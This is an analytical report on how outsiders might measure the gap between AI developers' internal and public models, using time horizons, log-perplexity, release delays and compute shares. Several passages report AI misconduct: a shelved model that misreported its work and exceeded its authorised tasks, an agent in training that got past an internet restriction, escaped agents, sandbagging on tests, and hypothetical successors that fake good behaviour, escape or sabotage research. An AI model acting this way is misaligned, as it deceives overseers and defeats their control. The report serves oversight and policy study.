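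Time horizons can only be measured reliably up to a limit set by the available tasks. METR gives a model tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to its success rate, and defines the time horizon as the length at which the curve crosses 50%. In August 2025 this was around two hours for GPT-5, as Delaney and Acharya reported, and METR had plenty of longer tasks. By May 2026 METR had warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. It published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol the following month and described them as not robust.

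A hypothetical example shows why the estimates become so imprecise. Suppose the suite's longest tasks are ten that take 16 hours each, and success typically falls from 80% to 50% when tasks become five times longer. The task length at which a model would succeed 50% of the time must then be extrapolated from shorter tasks if the model succeeds on most of these ten. A model that completes eight gets an estimated horizon of 80 hours, while one that completes seven gets about 43 hours.

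One task therefore changed the result almost twofold. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the doubling time of horizons at roughly four months, which would make that task equivalent to three to four months of progress. If the true gap is two months, an error of that size could hide it or make the public model look better than the internal one.

### OpenAI's log-perplexity figures

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post published by OpenAI on 22 November 2026, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes a measure that does not saturate as benchmarks do. He notes that testing GPT-2 on modern benchmarks would make little sense, and that models had largely saturated the benchmarks of GPT-2's time by the time of GPT-4. OpenAI has tracked log-perplexity throughout.

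Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The tester takes the probability that the model gave to the token which really did come next, takes the logarithm, and averages this over the whole passage with the sign reversed:

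**log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability given to the correct token)**

N is the number of tokens in the passage. A model that always predicted the next token with complete certainty would score 0, and worse predictions give higher scores. The model must not have seen the passage in training, or the score would partly reflect memory. OpenAI uses a fixed snapshot of its own internal code.

To make the scores easier to picture, the third column below converts them to the typical probability that each model gives to the correct token. This assumes the scores use natural logarithms, as is usual for this measure.

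| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Unnamed OpenAI model | about 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematics problems |
| No model yet named | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further capabilities, which OpenAI cannot predict |

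The differences look small, but the additional tokens that a better model gets right are presumably harder ones, since even GPT-3.5 could predict easy tokens such as a closing bracket. Pachocki adds that some of the text is inherently unpredictable, so the lowest achievable score is an unknown value above zero. As models approach this minimum, he expects smaller improvements in the score to correspond to larger gains in ability.

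OpenAI's chart also includes later models, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, describes a huge improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model. GPT-6.2 had appeared on 18 November on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to models, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI therefore already had a better model four days after a public launch, when the gap should be near its narrowest. The chart is unusually direct evidence because it puts an internal and a public model from the same company on one scale.

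The post's text gives numbers for only three models, so estimating the gap requires a rougher comparison. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, announced that the company's MAI-2 Base had scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol (reprinted in Mowshowitz). That gives an approximate figure for Sol. If Sol was still OpenAI's best public model when OpenAI moved to its 0.76 model, the gap at that moment was about 0.06. If Astra was already public by then, the gap was probably smaller.

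The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 0.08. The gap would be about three quarters of that step, and possibly more in ability if Pachocki is right about small improvements near the floor.

Converting the 0.06 gap into months is much harder. OpenAI's score fell by about 0.09 between GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-5.6 Sol, from the middle of 2026. At that average rate, the gap is a little over two years of progress. But Mowshowitz sees little difference on the chart between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out at the end of 2025, so nearly all of the fall must have happened in about six months. At that recent rate, the gap is about four months. The recent rate is the better choice because it reflects how quickly the company was improving its models during the delay, but an outsider who used the long-run average would overstate the gap by a factor of about six.

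### What log-perplexity misses

The most common objection is that log-perplexity depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Log-perplexity is the average error per token. Suppose two models predict a page of code equally well, but one tokenizer cuts the page into 250 tokens and the other into 200. The total error is the same, but the second model's score is 25% worse because the error is averaged over fewer tokens. Suleyman suggests reporting the error per byte of text instead, which would remove this effect.

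OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. If the newer tokenizer makes longer tokens, the chart would understate progress after GPT-4, which would partly explain the flat stretch. This would affect the long-run rate much more than the gap between one company's newest internal and public models on a given date, since those models usually share a tokenizer.

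It is much stronger for comparisons between companies, though Microsoft's result is a rare exception. Suleyman says MAI-2 Base uses OpenAI's tokenizer, and OpenAI permitted the use of its test set. But in October he told staff that the model outperformed the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol and had needed a quarter of the computing power, according to 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), a Chinese news report. By November he said only that it was in the same range. The two statements could rest on different tests, but they are a good reason to prefer published scores to a company's descriptions of them.

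The test set is small, which Mowshowitz says OpenAI admits. He reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI progress, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out. The test set also consists entirely of OpenAI's code, so a change in the training data that made a model much better at such code would lower the score without improving the model as much at biology or persuasion. Pachocki acknowledges a version of this problem when he says that how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities, because of what they were trained on.

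Log-perplexity's most serious weakness as a measure of the gap is that it covers only pretraining. Pachocki says that step-by-step reasoning makes models drastically more capable without changing their perplexity. On the chart, OpenAI's log-perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, even though Epoch's index rose from about 126 to 150. Mowshowitz notes that the advances of those years came almost entirely from reinforcement learning and reasoning, at least at OpenAI.

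A company could therefore keep a far more capable model inside while its log-perplexity gap was zero, by giving the same pretrained model more reinforcement learning. A log-perplexity gap can also appear before the models differ much in what they can do, because a new base model with an excellent score may be of little practical use until the company trains it further. MAI-2 Base was in roughly this position in October, when Microsoft had only recently finished pretraining it.

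Google DeepMind researchers object, according to the trade publication PYMNTS, that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. This is true but seems to miss the point of Pachocki's proposal, which treats the score as a sign of latent ability, not reliability. Mowshowitz's doubt is harder to answer. Many things about these models improved at the same time, so the fact that new mathematics appeared at 0.76 doesn't show that the lower score caused it. Pachocki himself says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which scores. Without such a forecast, an observer who learned that a company had an internal model at 0.70 would know that it was probably better than the public one, but wouldn't know which abilities had improved.

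A model that recognises a test may deliberately underperform, and Pachocki expects models to become more aware of evaluation. Log-perplexity still has an advantage here over most capability tests, because underperformance is probably less of a risk when the test only measures how well a base model predicts text. The company has more room to mislead than the model does, because it chooses the test set, runs the test, and decides which of its internal models to chart.

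Nobody outside a company can compel it to publish the number. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* noted that no other laboratory had published figures when OpenAI released its own. Microsoft could follow quickly only because it had access to OpenAI's test set. Anthropic had recently listed its shares, and Mowshowitz thinks securities law may make it difficult for the company to publish comparable figures before its quiet period ends on 14 December. The difficulty could possibly continue afterwards, since investors could ask why the number was missing from its prospectus.

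Pachocki wants companies to agree not to exceed certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can better understand and monitor their models. He also wants them to challenge the safety case for a new class of model before anyone uses it. Both proposals would require safety checks before internal deployment, much earlier than public release, but he did not propose a first limit or a date.

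### Mathematics from unreleased models

Mathematical proofs are useful evidence of an internal model's ability because outsiders can check them without access to the model. OpenAI had been testing its models on open problems for more than a year, and it began getting one solution after another when it switched to the 0.76 model. In October 2026, it published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors.

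Mills (2026), in the 24 November Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that a mathematician at Anthropic has put forward a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, using a research model that the company has not released. Other specialists need to check the claimed proof carefully before it can count for much. If it holds, it is stronger evidence of internal capability than any benchmark score.

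These results show the minimum that the internal models could do by a certain date. They don't measure the gap, because nobody has published what the best public models achieve on the same problems with the same computing power and expert help. Astra, a public model, solved the last FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no AI system had solved, so original mathematics is not exclusive to internal models. OpenAI also chose which manuscripts to publish, and without the number of failed attempts, readers can't tell whether the model solves most of the problems it is given or one in a thousand.

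Mathematical skill may be a poor guide to general skill. The competition model that OpenAI held back in 2025 was far ahead in mathematics, but it may not have been better than GPT-5 at writing software or planning a long project. An internal model that specialises in mathematics would produce a large gap on mathematics tests but perhaps none on hacking tests, and hacking is more relevant to most of the incidents recorded so far.

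### What the insiders told Axios

Mills reports the broader claim that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones. The article is based on more than two dozen unnamed sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. According to Mills, many employees no longer think the companies can safely release these models, and some people at both companies favour keeping future ones for internal use only.

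Two dozen sources at two companies is a lot, and people who work with the models are in a position to know. Neither company disputed the comparison in the replies Mills quotes. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic's said the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. The claim also fits the OpenAI chart and the mathematics.

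There are reasons to be cautious about claims that internal models are "far more powerful" than public ones. Alarmed employees are more likely than others to talk to journalists, and a reputation for having much better unreleased models can help an AI company with investors. The phrase is also vague, and could describe a gap of three months or a year. Some gap is normal, because a company that has finished its next model but is still testing it will always have something better than what it sells.

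Mills's article is decent evidence that the gap between internal and public models was large in November 2026, but only indirect evidence that it had grown. The gap its sources describe as widening is a different one, between what the best models can do and how well people can control them. That may well widen the internal-public gap too, because a company that can't control a model has a reason not to release it. However, the sources give no measurement of how far ahead internal models were a year earlier.

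### Pressure to release, and a steady public trend

Companies have a financial incentive to release their best models, because they pay for training either way but earn nothing from customers on a model they keep internal. A company that withholds a better model for a year may also find that competitors are selling something equivalent. Microsoft said it had matched the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol within a few months of Sol's release. Mills's own sources fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety, which would narrow the gap. OpenAI's recent releases show how strong the pressure to release is. GPT-6.2 reached OpenRouter only 11 weeks after the company began to release the first version of GPT-6 Astra, in an autumn when OpenAI was under intense scrutiny over escaped agents.

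Delaney and Acharya's argument about competitors supports the opposite conclusion, and it gets stronger as models contribute more to AI research. But a company could sell a model good enough to beat its rivals' products while keeping its best research model for its own staff. Customers would then see regular new releases, and the gap could still grow.

Public scores show little sign of a change in pace. On Epoch's index, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, about 16 points a year, which is close to the rate since 2024. Public scores would probably have slowed if companies had been holding back much more than before, and sped up if internal progress had accelerated sharply and releases had followed after the usual delay. The simplest explanation for the steady rate is that neither happened on a large scale before the summer of 2026.

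This is also a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from OpenAI's chart. The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models, including its public ones, fell steeply during 2026, but the public index rose at about its normal rate. A gap of 0.06 in log-perplexity may therefore correspond to a fairly ordinary gap in overall capability.

Faster internal progress and a longer release delay could also cancel out in the public scores. Suppose that internal models improve by 30 ECI points a year, twice the historical rate, while the release delay grows from two months to eight over that year. Customers then receive only six months' worth of internal progress in twelve months, so public scores rise by 15 points, as before. Meanwhile, the gap between internal and public models grows from 5 points to 20. An outsider who saw only the public scores would not notice the change without also knowing each model's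 release delay.

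## The time from the end of training to release

Release delay is the time from a stated starting point, such as the end of training, to the day any customer can use the model. It shows how long a company had the model before selling access to it. Multiplying the delay by the rate of progress gives a rough estimate of the gap between internal and public models. The release date is public, but usually only the company knows when the delay began.

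### Where to start and stop the clock

The period could start when pretraining ends, when later training (mostly reinforcement learning) ends, or when employees first use the model for real work. It could end when the company announces the model, releases it to selected organisations, or releases it to everyone. The table shows all nine combinations for an invented model. Its pretraining ends on 1 March, employees start using it on 20 April, and later training ends on 10 May. The company announces it on 25 May, begins a limited release on 5 June, and releases it to the public on 25 June.

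| Clock starts | Days to announcement | Days to limited release | Days to public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 85 | 96 | 116 |
| First internal use | 35 | 46 | 66 |
| End of later training | 15 | 26 | 46 |

A company could truthfully report the time from the end of training to release as 15 days if it wanted to look fast, or as 116 days if it wanted to look careful.

The end of pretraining is a fairly clear date, but developers spend much of the time after it still building the model. The end of later training is closer to what most people mean by a finished model. First internal use is the best starting point for judging risk inside the company, because insiders and agents can start doing harm with the model at about that time. Starting there leaves out accidents during training, such as those at OpenAI in May 2026, and the date depends on whether use by five researchers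 counts or only use by the whole staff. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, so it could settle the date fairly easily for its own models by publishing when each one passed.

The release date can be unclear too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reserve their most capable hacking configurations for vetted users, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* by the consultancy Futurum. GPT-6 Astra became public in September 2026, but only in a version that refuses advanced hacking work. The less restricted version is still not public, so its time from the end of training to release can't yet be measured.

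### When training has no last day

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 18 August 2026, 16 days before GPT-6 Astra's limited release, some Astra training met OpenAI's new security rules and many other Astra workloads remained paused. Astra was a family of checkpoints, so an outsider can't tell whether, by that date, OpenAI had finished training the version that customers got.

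Further training to repair faults makes the end of training even harder to date. Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 June, and tests then show that it lies about its work. The company trains it further until 17 July and releases it on 1 August. The delay is 61 days counted from the first finish but only 15 counted from the second. A rival that found the same fault, ignored it and released its model 30 days after finishing training would look slower, and therefore more careful, if the company's delay were counted from the second finish.

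Moving safety work into training could also shorten the time from the end of training to release, without any loss of care, if it leaves less of that work to do afterwards. OpenAI, for example, now applies its main alignment techniques at more stages of reinforcement learning.

### What companies have disclosed

Few starting dates for this period are public. OpenAI reported in its GPT-4 system card that the model finished training in August 2022. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a 2026 post from the forecasting group AI Futures, dates the first internal use of Claude Mythos Preview to 24 February. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Anthropic had the model available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, which puts the announcement on 7 April or later.

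For GPT-6 Astra, the time from the end of training to release is known only to be at least 27 days. OpenAI determined on 7 August that the model might have critical hacking abilities, so it must have existed by then. The limited release to customers in a programme called Daybreak began on 3 September, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The newest date in the table comes from Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026), a Japanese report on GPT-6.2.

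| Model | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of training, August 2022 (day unknown) | Public release, 14 March 2023 | 195 to 225 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use, 24 February 2026 | Announcement, 7 April 2026 or later (inferred) | At least 42 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use, 24 February 2026 | Still not public on 29 September 2026 | More than 217 days |
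| GPT-6 Astra | Existed by 7 August 2026 (inferred) | Limited release, 3 September 2026 | At least 27 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | Existed by 7 August 2026 (inferred) | Public release, later in September 2026 (inferred) | At least 28 days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Existed by 28 September 2026 (inferred) | Still held back on 18 November 2026 | At least 51 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Unknown | Public release, 17 November 2026 | Unknown |
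| Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Carbon | Unknown | On sale by 17 November 2026 (inferred) | Unknown |

These figures can't show whether delays are growing, because GPT-4's delay is measured from the end of training, and none of the 2026 models has a public date for that. Mythos Preview is the only one with a date for first internal use. The Astra figures are minimums and could be far too low, because they count from the first day an outsider can be sure the model existed.

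Employees were probably using the GPT-6.2 models for some time before launch. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that many of its staff use Sol, the smaller model, by default. The date they started would be more useful to an outsider than most of the benchmark scores in a launch announcement.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

A list of release delays leaves out models that are never released. The best-known recent case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026 but shelved on 28 September. In internal tests, the model did not always accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, as Rai reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026). It also relied on outside tools when that was unsafe, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

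The model had become less prone to what OpenAI calls laziness, which is giving up when a task gets hard. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between persistence and staying within scope.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The next day, it still gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI withheld only part of the GPT-6.1 generation, since the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol reached customers.

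If GPT-6.2 Astra is a corrected GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released the shelved model under a new number 50 days after cancelling its release. If the two came from separate training runs, GPT-6.1 Astra may never become public, though OpenAI could still be using it internally. OpenAI did not say whether it would keep testing the model internally, according to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*.

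Leaving out models that are never released can move the indicator in the wrong direction. Suppose a company would have released three models 40, 50 and 60 days after training ended, a median of 50. If it withholds the slowest one because of safety concerns, the median for the released models falls to 45. The company appears to release faster, although it has become more cautious and kept more capability in-house.

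### Counting the models that are still waiting

Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Their survival times aren't known yet, but leaving them out would make the disease look deadlier than it is. The usual solution is the Kaplan-Meier method, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. It uses the fact that these patients have survived at least this long. Similarly, an unreleased model's release delay is at least the time since its training ended.

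Suppose a company has finished training five models. It released three of them 30, 45 and 60 days after training ended. The other two are still unreleased after 90 and 120 days. The median time to release for the three released models is 45 days.

The Kaplan-Meier estimate goes through the release days in order. For each day, count the models that had reached it without being public, and work out what fraction of them stayed unreleased. Then multiply this fraction by the result from the previous release day:

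**share still unreleased after day t = product of (1 − d/n) over all release days up to t**

Here n is the number of models still waiting just before a release day, and d is the number released on it.

| Day | Models waiting (n) | Released (d) | Fraction that stayed unreleased | Share still unreleased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 80% |
| 45 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 60 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 60% × 2/3 = 40% |

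The median is day 60, the first day on which the share of models still unreleased is 50% or less. The share stays the same on days 90 and 120 because the company released no model on those days.

In this case, taking the median of all five waiting times gives the same answer, because both unreleased models have already waited longer than the slowest released one. The method is more useful when an unreleased model is still young. If the 90-day-old model were only 40 days old, the estimated share still unreleased would be 80% after day 30, as before. That model would then drop out of the count at day 40, since nobody knows what will happen to it next. The release of one of the three remaining models on day 45 would lower the share to 53%, and the release of one of the remaining two on day 60 would lower it to 27%. The median would still be 60 days, but wrongly treating the 40 days as a finished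 delay would give 45.

The method assumes that models that drop out of the count are as likely to be released later as those that remain. A model that the company shelved for deceiving its testers is clearly less likely to be released. Where a company has abandoned models for good, the share released within a fixed time is a safer figure to report. In the original example, that share is 60% within 60 days.

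Sometimes the median can't be calculated. If the company had two more models still unreleased after 100 days, only three of seven would be public, and the share unreleased would stop at 57%, above the 50% needed for a median. That would still be informative, because it would mean the company had kept most of its models internal for longer than its slowest release took. With so few models, though, one more release could change the result, and the real dates above are too few and too inconsistent to make the calculation worthwhile.

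### Testing, hidden use or a pause

Even when the delay is measured accurately, companies with the same delay may have used their models very differently and taken different amounts of risk. Suppose three companies each take 60 days from first internal use to release. The first lets only a few testers use the model. The second gives it to its entire research staff and thousands of agents on the first day. The third stops all work with the model for five weeks after an accident. The second company has taken by far the most risk.

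Testing and internal use also overlap. Before a public release, OpenAI examines alerts triggered by employees' use of the model, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Longer internal use may therefore expose more faults but give the model more chances to do damage.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that stoppages can affect the time from the end of training to release in different ways. Right after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored limited, more secure code execution fairly quickly. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release.

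If a two-week pause like this comes after employees have started using the model but before training ends, it adds two weeks to the time from first internal use to release. It doesn't change the time from the end of training to release, because training also ends two weeks later.

The next pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. It began after an agent in training got past an internet restriction. Mint reports that a monitor alerted staff after 15 minutes and that they stopped the run about two and a half hours later. *OpenAI pausa entrenamiento de sus modelos*, an Associated Press story carried in Spanish by América TeVé, dates the company-wide decision to Friday 25 September. The pause therefore lasted 11 days if counted from the stopped run, or six if counted from the company-wide order. It also covered use of these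 models with tools, so it probably reduced the risk inside the company while it lasted, though it also lengthened any release delay.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra during those 11 days, but this was separate from the escape, which OpenAI said involved a different model. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's test results. OpenAI expects to pause again as AI advances, so future delays will probably include more such stoppages.

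Anthropic, by contrast, said in August that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. By November it had delayed pretraining for a recent model to strengthen security, Business Today reports. None of the three clocks measures that delay, because it happened before any of them started. This is a serious weakness in the indicator, since stopping before a dangerous model exists is probably the most effective kind of pause.

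Governments can also delay release. *Beware delaying public deployment* mentions US export controls that delayed Claude Fable and federal restrictions on the release of GPT-5.6. The controls on Fable may also have delayed its use inside Anthropic. If so, the time from first internal use to release would understate the delay the controls caused.

To tell these explanations apart, an outsider would need a short log for each model. The dates of each round of tests and any retraining that followed would show how much of the delay was testing. The number of employees and agents with access each week, and how much they used the model, would show hidden use. For pauses, the log would need to include when each kind of work stopped and restarted, and whether employees kept access to the model in the meantime. The original release plan would also help. Outsiders could see that something had gone wrong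 with GPT-6.1 Astra largely because OpenAI had planned to release it in October.

### The dispute over delaying release

*Beware delaying public deployment* argues that companies shouldn't delay a public release unless they also slow down development and internal use. The main risk it describes is an AI that automates research inside a company and builds a more capable successor. If that successor could seize power once public, its goals would depend on the AI that built it, so a safety test just before release would come too late. The successor might fake good behaviour in the test, outmanoeuvre the people trying to hold it back, or escape. Competition would also push the company to release it.

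The post adds that a long delay leaves everyone outside the company with an outdated idea of what AI can do. It illustrates this with the fictional scenario *AI 2027*, in which only the leading company and a few senior officials see AI improving explosively, which is partly why nobody acts effectively. Public release also spreads power more widely and gives outside safety researchers better systems to study. The post's guess is that opening a model only to selected partners would lose most of these benefits.

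The case for withholding a model rests on what it might do once millions of people have it. Jain said that OpenAI wants development to be safe wherever it happens, but sets "an extremely high bar" for models that it ships to users. A released model that exceeds its instructions, like GPT-6.1 Astra, would do so in many customers' email accounts and code. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that Neera Tanden, a former adviser in the Biden White House, argued that nobody should release technology they can't control. The employees who spoke to Axios were divided. According to unwire.hk's Chinese-language article *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026), the companies have discussed keeping their strongest models internal or opening them only for business, science and mathematics, and some researchers want to stop training new models altogether.

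In its post, AI Futures concedes that delays reduce misuse in the near term, but judges that their effect is unclear over roughly one to five years and that they are likely to make misuse worse in the long run. It also accepts that biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but thinks developers can more easily block help with biological attacks without hindering defenders.

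The post also considers always keeping public models well behind, so that defenders have the better tools. This would be expensive and require discipline, and if public models later improved in one jump, society would be less prepared than after steady progress. Its main reservation about release is that competitors can use a public model to speed up their research, or train their own models on its output. On balance it still favours release, though with little confidence.

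The incidents since then, which ITPro traces largely to internal evaluations, support the post's view that internal use is dangerous, but they are much weaker evidence for releasing models early. Releasing the Hugging Face prototype would not have prevented the break-in, and the public learned about the danger from reports on the incident, without access to the model. If companies described their internal models in detail, they could provide some of the warning that the post wants from release. The post responds that people understand a model's true capabilities better when they can use it. This is plausible but less important for a model whose known fault is that it misreports its own actions.

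Its advice to slow both sides together is easier to accept, and OpenAI partly followed it in September. But the pause in training lasted 11 days at most, while 50 days passed between the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra and the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. For most of that time, OpenAI could train new models while GPT-6 Astra remained the best model it offered customers. The internal-public gap could therefore have widened despite the pause.

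Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, supports the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but objects that a private company made it, apparently alone. An outside authority with that power would still have to decide what happens to a withheld model inside the company. AI Futures' post gives a radical answer for models that are nearly able to automate AI research, which is that companies should release them to the public before using them for that research. It acknowledges that internal use may help a company judge whether a model is safe, but favors holding the first trials somewhere with lower stakes. Under this rule, the time from first use in AI research to public release would always be zero or negative, and a positive figure would show that a company had broken the rule.

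## The share of computing power used inside the company

Companies with the same release delay can use a model very differently before releasing it. The computing power used to run models for staff can reveal the difference, and companies already track computing closely because it is usually their largest cost. This measure also captures internal use after release, which measures of delay cannot.

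### Four uses of computing power

| Use | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Training runs | The final runs that produce the models a company releases |
| Experiments | Smaller trial runs, making training data, testing models, and training models that nobody will release |
| Internal inference | Running models for employees and in-house agents that do real work, such as writing code |
| Service to customers | Running models for people outside the company, whether or not they pay |

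The indicator is the third row as a share of all four:

**internal share = internal inference ÷ all computing power**

Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and uses 4 of them to run models for its own staff. Its internal share is 4%. One variant counts only inference, leaving out training and experiments. If customers use 36 units, the internal share of inference is 4 of 40 units, or 10%. Another variant is the share of internal inference that runs on models the public can't use. If those models use 1 of the 4 units, this unreleased share is 25%. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) asks developers to publish a similar fraction, though its definition of an internal model includes some that customers can also use.

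Internal inference is the category closest to risk before release because a model can only act while it is running. Someone can steal a stored checkpoint, but it can't write code or open a network connection. A model that researchers use all day can do both, and its output feeds into the next model. Transformer describes how such a model could fudge numbers in an experiment or nudge researchers towards dead ends. It would need only the access a research assistant normally has.

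The indicator covers everyday internal work, but models also run during reinforcement learning, when they attempt tasks, and during tests. The table above counts that computing as training or experiments, so the indicator misses the two settings where eight of the 13 known incidents inside developers happened, including the Hugging Face breach. These uses can take a lot of computing power. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), automated attacks on that model family's safeguards alone took the equivalent of about 700,000 hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. A company could also publish a wider figure that includes every use of a model inside the company.

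### GovAI's two metrics

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI is taking over the work of AI research. Two of them concern computing power.

The first indicator is how a company uses its computing power. The company would count the arithmetic operations its chips perform and calculate the shares used for pretraining, mid-training, post-training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and serving customers. Chan and colleagues would treat a shift towards internal inference as a possible sign of automation, especially if internal inference grows faster than service to customers. The comparison matters because a company would use more of both simply by growing.

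The feasibility of this metric has been rated moderate to high. Companies plan large training runs months ahead and reserve hardware for them, so much of the data already exists. Labelling how the computing power is used is harder. One program could tag each job as it reaches the computing cluster, and another could sort the logs of internal agents and chats. Companies organise their research differently and would probably label it differently too, so a trend within one company is more trustworthy than a comparison between two. A company that wanted a low figure could also mislabel its computing. For example, when an agent writes code and then launches an experiment with it, only the agent's own computing is internal inference, but the company could label all of it as an experiment.

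Chan and colleagues rate the metric as highly sensitive because rivals could learn from it how much computing power a company has and how productively its researchers use it. Many companies stopped disclosing even their pretraining compute in 2024. The paper therefore suggests that governments collect the figures confidentially and perhaps publish them as industry totals. These totals would show whether the industry as a whole was shifting computing power to internal use, but they would hide a shift by a single company.

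The second metric is the capital share of spending on research and development:

**capital share = computing costs for R&D ÷ all R&D spending × 100**

Most of the remaining spending goes on people. If AI systems take over researchers' tasks, money should move from salaries to computing, and the capital share should rise. Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of measuring the capital share as high, because any company that keeps accounts can calculate it, and its sensitivity as moderate, because it reveals less to rivals.

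The capital share is also much more ambiguous. Suppose a company spends $60 million on computing for research and $40 million on researchers, a capital share of 60%. If the price of renting chips doubles, it spends $120 million out of $160 million on computing, and the share rises to 75% without any change in who does the work. A larger training run has the same effect. Chan and colleagues acknowledge both problems and suggest combining the two metrics, so that an observer can tell whether the extra money went into training or inference. The capital share adds little to an assessment of where risk arises unless the observer also knows the distribution of computing, and an observer who knows that distribution hardly needs the capital share.

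Both metrics, like many others in the paper, measure automation that has already happened. Chan and colleagues also warn that companies might understate their figures for fear of government intervention, and that outsiders would find the figures hard to verify.

### Research spending as a substitute

Outsiders can't see internal inference, but some numbers exist for research computing as a whole, which is a rough proxy. In the oldest detailed estimate, Epoch AI put OpenAI's 2024 computing spending at about $5 billion on research and development and $1.8 billion on inference, so research took 74% of the total.

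That estimate depends on how many years OpenAI spread its research compute costs over. Press reports put OpenAI's 2024 costs at $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years and so doubled the $1 billion. With three years, research's share would have been 77%. The reports were based on documents that OpenAI had shown investors in September 2024, which included a projection for the last quarter. The cost of running models for OpenAI's own staff was not listed separately.

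Most research computing spending goes to experiments. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs behind released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D computing budget. The paper found shares of 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. These are shares of spending, which differ somewhat from shares of computation because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

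Research already used about three quarters of OpenAI's computing power in 2024, when agents did very little of that research. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher still used coding agents only modestly at the start of 2026. A company can therefore have a high research share with almost no internal deployment. The share can also fall while internal deployment grows quickly, if customers' use grows even faster.

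Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing, public since October 2026, has newer numbers but the same limitation. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that the prospectus puts the company's total computing and infrastructure costs at $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* breaks down the total. The figures for free access and research are the outlet's own estimates, and the percentages in the last row are calculated from them.

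| Anthropic's computing costs | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
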